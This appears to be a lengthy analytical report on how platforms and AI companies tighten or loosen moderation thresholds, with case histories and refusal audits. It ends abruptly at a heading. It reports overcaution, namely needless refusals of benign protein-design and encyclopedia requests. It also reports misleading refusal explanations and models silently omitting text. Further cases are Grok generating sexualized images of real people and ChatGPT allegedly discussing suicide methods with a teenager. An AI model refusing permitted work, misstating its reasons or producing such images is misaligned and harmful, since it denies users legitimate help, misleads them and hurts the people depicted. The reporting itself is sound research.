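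CCDH used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, to find comments that probably broke Meta's rules on threats, hateful conduct or bullying. CCDH's count of abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*. Threats against politicians of both parties increased, and those against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900.

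But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing by these totals changes the result considerably:

| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |
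| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 1,091 | 1,393 |

Threats and hate became about 70% more common per comment, a large increase but much smaller than the fourfold rise reported in headlines. Harassment did not become more common.

The raw numbers still matter to the politicians, because more friendly comments don't make a congresswoman who gets four times as many threats any safer. But the rate is a better measure of whether Meta's threshold moved, since a busier page will have more abuse even if moderation stays the same.

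Much of the extra traffic probably came from another decision Meta made in January 2025, which was to start recommending political content again after limiting how much of it people saw. This may have changed the mix of commenters as well as their number. People who see a politician's post because Facebook recommended it are less likely to support her than people who follow her, so they may be ruder on average. Even the 70% increase could therefore be partly due to recommendations.

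A smaller study found the same pattern. *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025), by ADL, a group that fights antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after February 4, 2025. Total comments rose eightfold at the same time, so the antisemitic share fell, although ADL describes the proportions as "relatively consistent". ADL concludes that Meta was reducing all its moderation, but that can't explain the eightfold rise, because only a small minority of comments were abusive enough to remove. A change in what Facebook recommended would explain the rise much better.

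CCDH applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so the increase can't include comments that Meta has since decided to allow. The increase might well be larger under the old hateful conduct rule, which would also count those comments.

The models' mistakes are probably a minor problem. Ynet gives their accuracy as about 79%, which probably means that human checkers agreed with 79% of the flags. If the figure applied to every comment, the models would have made more than a million errors in the second period alone, far more than the 78,000 comments they flagged. If 79% of the flags were correct, about 5,000 were wrong in the first period and 16,000 in the second. Correcting for them would not change the ratio between the periods unless the models made mistakes at a higher rate in one period than in the other.

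Deleted comments could distort the comparison more. If CCDH collected everything at once, Meta and the commenters had about six months longer to delete comments from the earlier period, which would make that period look cleaner than it was. American politics also changed when Trump took office that January. A count of comments to the same politicians on another platform would help separate the effect of Meta's rules from that of the general political mood.

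Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not respond to the study's claims without seeing all of it. Its reply did not mention threats, and its claim about hateful conduct relies on the shortened rule and covers everything that people view. Comments to politicians are a tiny part of that, so hateful comments could become much more common on their pages without noticeably changing the overall figure. WIRED had sent Meta a list of the comments cited in the study, but the company did not comment on them. Many of the examples disappeared from Facebook hours before CCDH published. If Meta removed them, it apparently agreed that they broke its rules but had not found them or acted on them earlier.

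### What users said

Surveys can pick up abuse that Meta no longer counts. For the main one, *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), the campaign groups UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD surveyed women, LGBTQ people, people of color and members of other groups that Meta's rules protect. Of the 7,032 respondents in 86 countries, 72% said harmful content aimed at these groups had increased since January 2025, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves. About two thirds had seen harmful content, and more than a quarter had been targets of it.

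The groups recruited respondents through their own email lists and social media accounts. Most people who join such a list already care about online hate, and those who had noticed more of it had an extra reason to answer. The organizers avoided paid advertising because they feared that trolls would skew the results, and they acknowledge that the results do not apply to all Meta users. The groups were also petitioning against Meta's changes and had collected more than 136,000 signatures, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*.

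The questions were another source of bias. One asked how concerned people were about harmful content "following Meta's recent rollbacks", which reminded them of the change before they answered. Nobody had surveyed the same people in 2024, so the answers depend on what people remembered after months of news coverage about Meta allowing more hate.

The 72% figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate for Facebook as a whole. The respondents' descriptions of what happened to them are more informative. One said they had reported at least ten comments inciting violence against LGBT people and were told within a minute that Facebook had found nothing wrong. If so, relying on user reports failed in a case where the content probably still broke the rules. A survey that asked a random sample of users the same questions every year would be much better evidence, and it would not depend on Meta's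 definitions.

### Twitter before and after the takeover

Researchers can also avoid relying on a platform's changing rules by measuring hate speech with their own fixed definition. Daniel Hickey and colleagues did this in *X under Musk's Leadership* (2025), which covers Twitter from January 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Elon Musk bought the company than in the months before, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Likes on hateful posts doubled. However, the increase began just before the purchase, and the study doesn't attribute it to any particular policy.

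Twitter's old rule was strict, but the company enforced it weakly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on all 375 million public tweets posted in the 24 hours beginning on September 21, 2022, five weeks before the takeover. Native speakers labeled 540,000 of them in eight languages, using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the time. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

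People delete their own tweets, so Twitter's rules don't account for all of the missing 20%. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than ordinary ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely and adult content 17 points. Violent hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and the hateful tweets with the most likes and replies were, if anything, the least likely to disappear.

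Tonneau and colleagues think the previous management was mostly responsible for the poor enforcement, though the five months included Musk's first months as owner and his cuts might have contributed. The moderators from before his takeover stayed for roughly the first month, when they should have caught the worst tweets, and leaving out accounts that Musk later restored didn't change the result. An earlier study of English tweets from 2020 found an even lower removal rate, 3.6% after a month.

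Weak enforcement limits how much harm a company can do by dropping a rule. If 80 of every 100 hateful posts stay up under the rule, ending all removals raises the number to 100, an increase of 25%. Hickey and colleagues found an increase twice that large, so people were probably also posting more hate. Likewise, for looser filters alone to make hateful comments to members of Congress 70% more common, Facebook would have had to be removing more than 40% of them before the change. Leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues cite suggest it removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

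This limit is only approximate. The tweets were collected ten minutes after posting, so anything that filters had removed by then is missing, and Facebook's filters may have caught much more by 2024. People may also post more abuse once they expect to get away with it, an effect of the looser rule that wouldn't show up as fewer removals. Still, a before-and-after count that doesn't account for what people post and what the platform recommends will overstate the effect of moderation.

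Tonneau and colleagues attribute the weak enforcement to spending rather than technology. When used to remove hate automatically, every filter they tested either made many mistakes or missed much of it, but the filters were good at choosing which tweets a person should check first. They estimate that this approach would prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate with the number of moderators X reported in 2023. Preventing 80% of the exposure to hate in English would cost at most about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, far below the maximum fine under British law. Germany already required platforms by law to remove illegal hate speech, with fines of up to €50 million, yet tweets in German were no more likely to be removed than tweets in other languages. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because German regulators had fined platforms for faulty reporting and procedures,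 not for leaving hate speech up.

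## Case histories: when AI companies changed what assistants may say

Like the platforms, AI companies have both tightened and loosened their thresholds. OpenAI announced stricter rules for teenagers in September 2025 and looser ones for adults four weeks later. Judging such a change requires knowing what the old and new rules allowed, who was pressing the company, what reason it gave, and whether the change lasted. Whether a change lasted is the hardest to judge, because the oldest one described here is less than two years old.

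### OpenAI's appeal to intellectual freedom

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and a much longer one on February 12, 2025. The new version encouraged models to give thoughtful answers on politically and culturally sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", provided the model isn't causing significant harm. The new version still prohibited detailed bomb-making instructions and violations of personal privacy.

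OpenAI also intended the new text to cover every valid reason for a model to refuse, which was probably the more important change. Under an open-ended rule, the people who train a model can teach it to decline anything that seems risky. If the list of reasons is complete, refusing for any other reason is a mistake.

OpenAI attributed the changes to outside feedback, its own research, and pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. But Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, Meta had loosened its rules two weeks before he did, and Republicans had long accused chatbots of left-wing bias. ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies*, a short news item, links the new spec to the change of administration, but its only evidence is the timing. OpenAI told TechCrunch it was not trying to appease Trump. Users had complained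 about needless refusals since ChatGPT's first months, so OpenAI had reason enough to revise the rules without the election. The election may better explain why OpenAI presented the revision as a matter of freedom.

The company reported that its models followed the new spec much better than its best model of May 2024 had, but acknowledged that the policy change might explain some of the difference. As with Meta's prevalence figures, compliance can improve just because the rule is looser.

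The principle has lasted so far, with the October 2025 version still limiting refusals to specific categories. Repeated audits are needed to determine whether the models in fact refuse less.

### The government as a buyer of neutral models

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and do not favor ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A model may still take a political position if the user asks it to. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks these rules, the vendor must pay for the model's removal.

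The order covers only what the government buys, and vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts and specifications. A company that had already published a model specification therefore had little to rewrite. OpenAI published a test of political bias that October and Anthropic published one in November, but both had been working on political bias before the order. The order gave them a reason to publish that work, but there is little sign that it changed a harm threshold.

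It is also unclear whether the order loosens or tightens limits on what models say. A neutral model should refuse fewer political questions but also volunteer fewer opinions. The order mattered more as a precedent, because it used federal contracts to influence what a model may say. Seven months later, the Pentagon tried the same approach with much larger penalties.

### Adult mode, announced and abandoned

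Under the February 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT was allowed to write erotica only in limited contexts, though OpenAI said it was exploring how to allow more for adults. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would get erotica in December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now safely relax most of those restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) quotes the principle he appealed to, "treat adult users like adults".

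OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment first.

The Next Web, citing the *Financial Times*, describes several objections to the erotica feature. Some employees doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission. Advisers on the company's own council warned that users could form unhealthy attachments, and one said ChatGPT might become a "sexy suicide coach". Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In terms of the cost rule, the investors were saying that OpenAI lost little by refusing erotica but could lose a lot in a scandal.

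OpenAI also faced technical problems unrelated to outside pressure. It had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and undoing that training was harder than its engineers expected. When they trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. This supports the idea that trained behavior is harder to loosen than a filter setting.

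OpenAI planned to keep teenagers out of explicit chats by using a classifier to estimate each user's age, but the classifier was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If it had been wrong equally often for all ages, 100,000 of every million teenagers would have had access to those chats. That error rate is tolerable for deciding who sees milder content but much too high for explicit chats.

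It is unclear which objection decided the matter, though The Next Web suggests it may have been the investors'. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, the same week, so it may have made the decision partly to cut consumer projects and concentrate on its main business. The lawsuits over users' deaths strengthened every other objection, because OpenAI already had to explain ChatGPT's conversations in court and had good reason to avoid a more intimate version.

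The erotica rule for ordinary users never changed. The pressure prevented a loosening, and comparing successive rules doesn't show that kind of effect.

### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in a document for investors it listed them among the top risks to its business.

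OpenAI began responding within days of the Raine suit. It promised parental controls in early September and introduced them at the end of that month. On September 16, Altman wrote that OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. He said ChatGPT would not flirt with them or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction widely in January 2026 and launched ChatGPT for Teens in August.

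The limits on teenagers' questions about weapons followed on October 30. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits also cover security systems. If ChatGPT ends several of a user's chats because they show a fixation on violence, OpenAI may pause the account. The company also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, which a refusal rate would not capture.

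Age prediction lets a company use two thresholds instead of one. Suppose it gives a needless refusal a weight of 1 for either age group, and a harmful answer a weight of 19 for an adult and 49 for a teenager. It would then refuse questions with more than a 5% chance of being harmful from adults, and more than a 2% chance from teenagers. If a question had a 3% chance, it would answer an adult but refuse a teenager. OpenAI was facing lawsuits from parents over teenagers and complaints from adults about being treated like children. Separate thresholds explain how it could, within a month, promise tighter rules for teenagers and looser rules for adults.

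Sorting users by age adds another threshold, because the age classifier needs a cut-off. If OpenAI sets it cautiously, more adults end up with a teenager's assistant. Constantin explains that the system now keeps checking for new signals of age and that adults it misjudges can prove their age through an outside company. Because those adults can still get the answer after an identity check, a cautious cut-off has fewer drawbacks for OpenAI.

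OpenAI loosened some rules for adults but tightened others. Under the October rules, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct how an attacker got his weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even if the details are available elsewhere online. Withholding such details does little to stop a determined attacker, so the rule makes more sense if the danger is that long conversations feed an obsession, or if OpenAI expects transcripts to be used against it in lawsuits. The rule will also make ChatGPT less useful to historians and crime novelists.

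Since the Raine suit, every change OpenAI has announced for teenagers has been toward more caution. This fits the prediction that liability tightens thresholds and keeps them tight, but it is not yet a strong test, because the publicity has not died down. In October 2025, seven weeks after the suit, Altman promised to relax the mental health restrictions for adults. That fits the prediction less well, because adults' families can sue too, and some have.

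### Character.AI and Meta: what chatbots may say to minors

Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. The mother of the fourteen-year-old sued the company in October 2024, and that December it introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers. On October 28, 2025, two senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25.

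The company openly acknowledged the pressure, citing news reports and questions from regulators. It also gave up less than it seemed to, since its chief executive said that fewer than a tenth of users reported being under 18. The mother's lawsuit did the most to prompt the ban, which was still in place when the company settled the case in January 2026.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of the internal standards that told Meta's staff and contractors what the company's chatbots could say, including to minors. The document ran to more than 200 pages, far longer than Meta AI's public use policy. One passage allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

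Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and that it had removed the passages about romance with children after the reporters asked about them. Few cases have such clear evidence that outside pressure caused the change. A spokesman called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, but members of its legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved the document. Meta more likely accepted the passages while they were private and removed them because it could not defend them in public.

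Meta did not change some other passages that Reuters had questioned. Two weeks later, with a senator investigating and 44 state attorneys general demanding better protection for children, it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Meta had loosened its rules on hateful conduct a year before, so it too was moving different thresholds in opposite directions.

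### Grok and sexualized images of real people

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had marketed its assistant Grok as less restricted than its rivals. In late December 2025, users of X discovered that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and have Grok undress her to a bikini or less. Some of the photographs were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days.

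xAI's written rules already banned pornographic images of real people and any sexual images of children. Almost none of this required a change of rule, and xAI could have prevented much of it by enforcing the rule it had. At first Musk joked about the images and said that users who made illegal content would face the consequences.

On January 9, 2026, X limited Grok's image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also made the feature a paid one. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. On January 14, X announced that it would stop all users, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day.

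Musk had let advertisers leave rather than restore Twitter's old rules, but he gave way over Grok's sexualized images within about two weeks. A national block cuts off every user in a country, and laws on intimate images carry penalties that an owner cannot simply accept. Almost nobody defended the images as political speech. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok in early February, it still often produced sexualized pictures of people the reporters told it had not consented.

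### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In most of the cases so far, a company tightened its rules under pressure or dropped a plan to loosen them. In early 2026, however, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic loosen its rules, and Anthropic refused part of the demand.

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for military work considerably under pressure from the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy that applied to this work by January 2026, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. When the department asked Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to permit "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions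 but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or switch the model off, and Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had a monitor that recorded risk scores Anthropic could not read. Training might still have made Claude decline some requests, but the dispute was only about the contract.

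*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. That objection could disappear as the technology improves, and he allowed that such weapons may eventually be critical for national defense. He also argued that surveillance law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, a problem that more reliable models would make worse.

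The department argued that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, his worry about a supplier's veto was reasonable, at least for a contract that worked that way. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

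On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26, pointing out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

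At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage and suggests that the designation was partly a bargaining tool.

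### The rival's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use its models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said it shared the concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons and would use technical safeguards against both. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind classifiers that OpenAI operates and can update.

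Anthropic insisted on a written rule that it had no way to enforce, while OpenAI accepted a broad written rule but kept control of some of the enforcement. OpenAI's arrangement could in principle restrain more, but outsiders can't check it. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof the contract would stay within its stated limits.

Many users sided with Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day and that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. The percentage is hard to interpret without the usual number of uninstalls. By March 2, OpenAI had negotiated new language that ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The department had also confirmed that agencies such as the NSA would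 not use OpenAI's services under this contract. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deemed 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) quotes Altman's admission that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday".

OpenAI described the new language as a clarification of what both parties already intended. The backlash probably explains why the change came within three days. The Pentagon also accepted an explicit limit from OpenAI on one of the subjects over which it was punishing Anthropic, though the two companies' proposals may have differed in detail.

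### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. The California court ruled on August 27, 2026, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The older law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models of its kind. Its remaining justification was that officials did not trust the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose penalties this broad.

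On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion, in which two of the three judges read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do something. The question, they wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it cannot alter a model once the military has it. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot use the same version forever.

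The definitions differ, so both courts could be right about their own statutes, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on that point. But they disagree about free speech. The California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. The evidence partly supports both findings. Anthropic would probably have kept its contracts if it had signed, whatever it said in public. But if the government had only wanted different terms, it would not have needed to forbid contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work.

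The appeals ruling can influence AI companies that have not faced a designation themselves. If any restriction that a supplier builds into a model can count as manipulation, the government can treat a safety rule as a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaces Anthropic will also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argued that it would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major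 cases since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

### Why Anthropic could refuse

Anthropic's two limits meet the definition of a durable commitment, since the company kept them after they became expensive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. No law required the limits, and a rival had just accepted broader terms, so the earlier prediction about voluntary promises implied that Anthropic would give in.

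But the surge in downloads showed that some customers valued Anthropic's refusal, and the government still wanted its technology. In April 2026, with the designation in force, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model, while Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together. A company with a less capable model would have had much less room to refuse. Backing down would also have hurt the company, because Anthropic had told the public and its own employees that giving up these limits would contradict its reason for existing.

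One refusal does not show that a company will generally keep its commitments. Anthropic's promises about pausing development have a different history. The company also tightened Fable 5's filters that June to get the government to lift its export controls. Within four months, the same administration punished Anthropic for being too restrictive and then for not being restrictive enough.

### Speed and direction by type of pressure

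| Pressure | Case | Result | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press questions | Meta's chatbot guidelines | Tightened | Days |
| Users leaving | OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Tightened on paper | About 3 days |
| National blocks and investigations | Grok's images | Tightened, incompletely | About 2 weeks |
| Lawsuits over deaths | OpenAI's rules for teenagers | Tightened repeatedly | Days, then over a year of further steps |
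| Lawsuit, press and regulators | Character.AI | Tightened, then banned minors from chat | About 2 months, then a year |
| Investors, advisers and staff | Adult mode | Prevented a loosening | About 5 months |
| Change of administration | February 2025 Model Spec | Loosened, cause unproven | About 3 weeks |
| Government as customer | Anthropic's military terms | Loosened, except for two limits | Months |

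Companies respond fastest when the embarrassing fact is specific and the fix is easy, as when Meta could delete a few paragraphs and OpenAI could add a few to a contract. Lawsuits work more slowly, but they produced the longest run of changes in one direction, affecting trained behavior and product design as well as written rules. Government pressure had the most varied results. It worked quickly against Grok, where officials relied on existing law and had public support, but it failed to win the last two concessions sought from Anthropic, even with a much larger threat.

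Most of the changes in the table made assistants more restrictive, partly because reporters can document those changes more easily. A harmful answer has a victim, a transcript and often a lawyer, so reporters can describe exactly what the company changed afterward. Companies can loosen an assistant by retraining it or adjusting a filter, as Google did with Gemini's default settings. They often don't announce such changes, and nobody in particular has reason to complain.

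## Repeated audits of deployed models

By sending a model the same requests repeatedly and counting its refusals, outsiders can detect changes that the company doesn't announce. Some audits test one model on different dates, which can reveal a change made without a new release. Others compare successive versions, which shows how a new release differs from the last. Neither kind shows why the company made the change.

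### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an automated audit covering 421 social issues. Most of the issues come from the Pew Research Center's research topics, and 20 are subjects that China censors heavily online. The researchers chose about ten Wikipedia articles for each issue, 3,121 different articles in all, and saved a fixed copy of each. Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat every article. Encyclopedia articles seldom contain anything a company would ban, so a refusal is more likely to reflect the topic than the wording.

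In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of the articles on subjects that China censors. GPT-5 refused 0.4% of those.

GPT-5's lower overall refusal rate agrees with OpenAI's statement that the model refuses less, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI raised a harm threshold. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the two rates are almost the same, at about 1.2% and 1.1%. But the stated reason isn't always believable. GPT-4.1 called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs too long to repeat, yet in more than 380 other cases it repeated a longer one. Some of the refusals that cite length may depend on the topic instead, and the answers don't show how many.

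Newer models such as GPT-5 increasingly avoid a task without refusing it, for example by replacing or leaving out part of the text. AI Watchman doesn't count these answers as refusals. Part of the fall in the refusal rate from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 may therefore come from a change in how the model declines.

DeepSeek was by far the most consistent. GPT-4.1 repeated 173 of the articles in some rounds and refused them in others, while DeepSeek did this with only seven articles in English and three in Chinese. Chinese law requires AI companies to restrict political content, and a permanent legal duty should produce steady refusals. An automatic filter that treats the same text the same way every time would also produce them, and many of DeepSeek's refusals were error codes rather than written answers.

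### Israel, abortion and the news

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had announced no change. Ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news, and Dai and colleagues suggest that the company may have been responding to outside pressure.

The timing is weak evidence for this. AI Watchman requests each of the topic's roughly ten articles once per round, so the rise amounts to about four more refusals. If GPT-4.1 always had a 40% chance of refusing each of ten articles, it would go from two or fewer refusals in one round to six or more in the next about 3% of the time. Such a jump is unlikely for any one topic, but AI Watchman tests 421 topics repeatedly. Although most are not this close to the threshold, a few large jumps would be unsurprising even if OpenAI changed nothing. Anyone who looks for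 an event to match a jump will usually find one, because subjects like Israel are nearly always in the news.

Refusals on other countries' global image stayed fairly stable, which suggests that something specific to Israel changed. But neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate moderation filter became stricter, and a company worried about its reputation would presumably start with its newest model. Dai and colleagues reply that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model. That is possible, but if it counts as a response to pressure, almost any pattern would. Researchers could test the claim better by naming the event and the expected change in advance, then comparing the topic with similar ones.

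In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion, after refusing none before. The Texas legislature was passing a bill that week to let private citizens sue people who supply abortion pills. GPT-4.1 became stricter on the subject about a week later. This time Dai and colleagues checked for chance by sending GPT-4.1 the same request 100 times:

| Article | Earlier record | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
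|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated) | Never refused | 0 |

The third row shows how misleading a single attempt can be. AI Watchman had recorded the article on anti-abortion movements as acceptable to GPT-4.1, which now refused it 75% of the time. The earlier rate is unknown because nobody ran 100 attempts in August, but if it had been 75% all along, even three rounds without a refusal would have happened less than 2% of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems right, but they don't claim to know whether the Texas bill contributed. GPT-5 cited medical instructions and dosages as the reason, but a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

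### Three versions of Claude

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 141 protein design requests. The requests come in 47 sets of three, and each set repeats the same task, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a given protein, with a different protein each time. The benign request uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline request uses a protein from a dangerous germ, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use request uses a toxin or a protein from an organism that American law controls especially strictly.

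In May 2026, 19 models each received every request five times, always with the same short system prompt. Three other AI models judged whether each answer was a refusal.

| Type of request | Refused by Opus 4.5 | Refused by Opus 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A safety threshold can evidently change a lot in a single release. Going by the majority of the five attempts, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same requests, while Opus 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which were benign.

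On these figures, the change hurt researchers considerably and had no visible benefit. But a benefit would have been hard to see, because the earlier versions already refused every dual-use request. All three versions also refused the 15 plainly harmful requests that Weidener and colleagues used as a check. Opus 4.7 may be better at catching disguised requests, which the test doesn't include.

The measures *c* and *d′* can help distinguish a moved threshold from a change in accuracy. Neither can be calculated from a refusal rate of 100%, because the corresponding *z* value is infinite, but the borderline requests can stand in for the harmful ones. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, *c* falls from about −0.5 to −1.2, so the threshold became much stricter. But *d′* also falls, from about 1.8 to 1.0, so refusals separated the two groups less well. This looks more like a blunter safeguard against protein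 design in general than a company simply moving its threshold.

That safeguard may not be in the model itself. The judges gave the same reason, a safety policy, for 99.8% of the refusals by Claude models, and Weidener and colleagues think a filter with a few standard replies would explain this. A filter can have a large effect on refusals. When Anthropic later retrained the filter for Fable 5, biology refusals fell greatly while the model stayed the same.

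Because Weidener and colleagues tested all three versions in the same month, their results don't show how Opus 4.5 behaved when it was new. If Anthropic had changed the filter on its older models before May 2026, the comparison would not reveal it. The results also don't show that outside pressure played a role. Anthropic may have added protection because the new model was more capable, which would be a response to evidence of danger.

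Refusal rates differed more between companies than between versions of Claude. Across all 141 requests, they ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use requests but only 3.0% of the benign ones, which shows that a model can refuse most dual-use requests without refusing most benign ones.

### Newer GPT and Claude models that refused less

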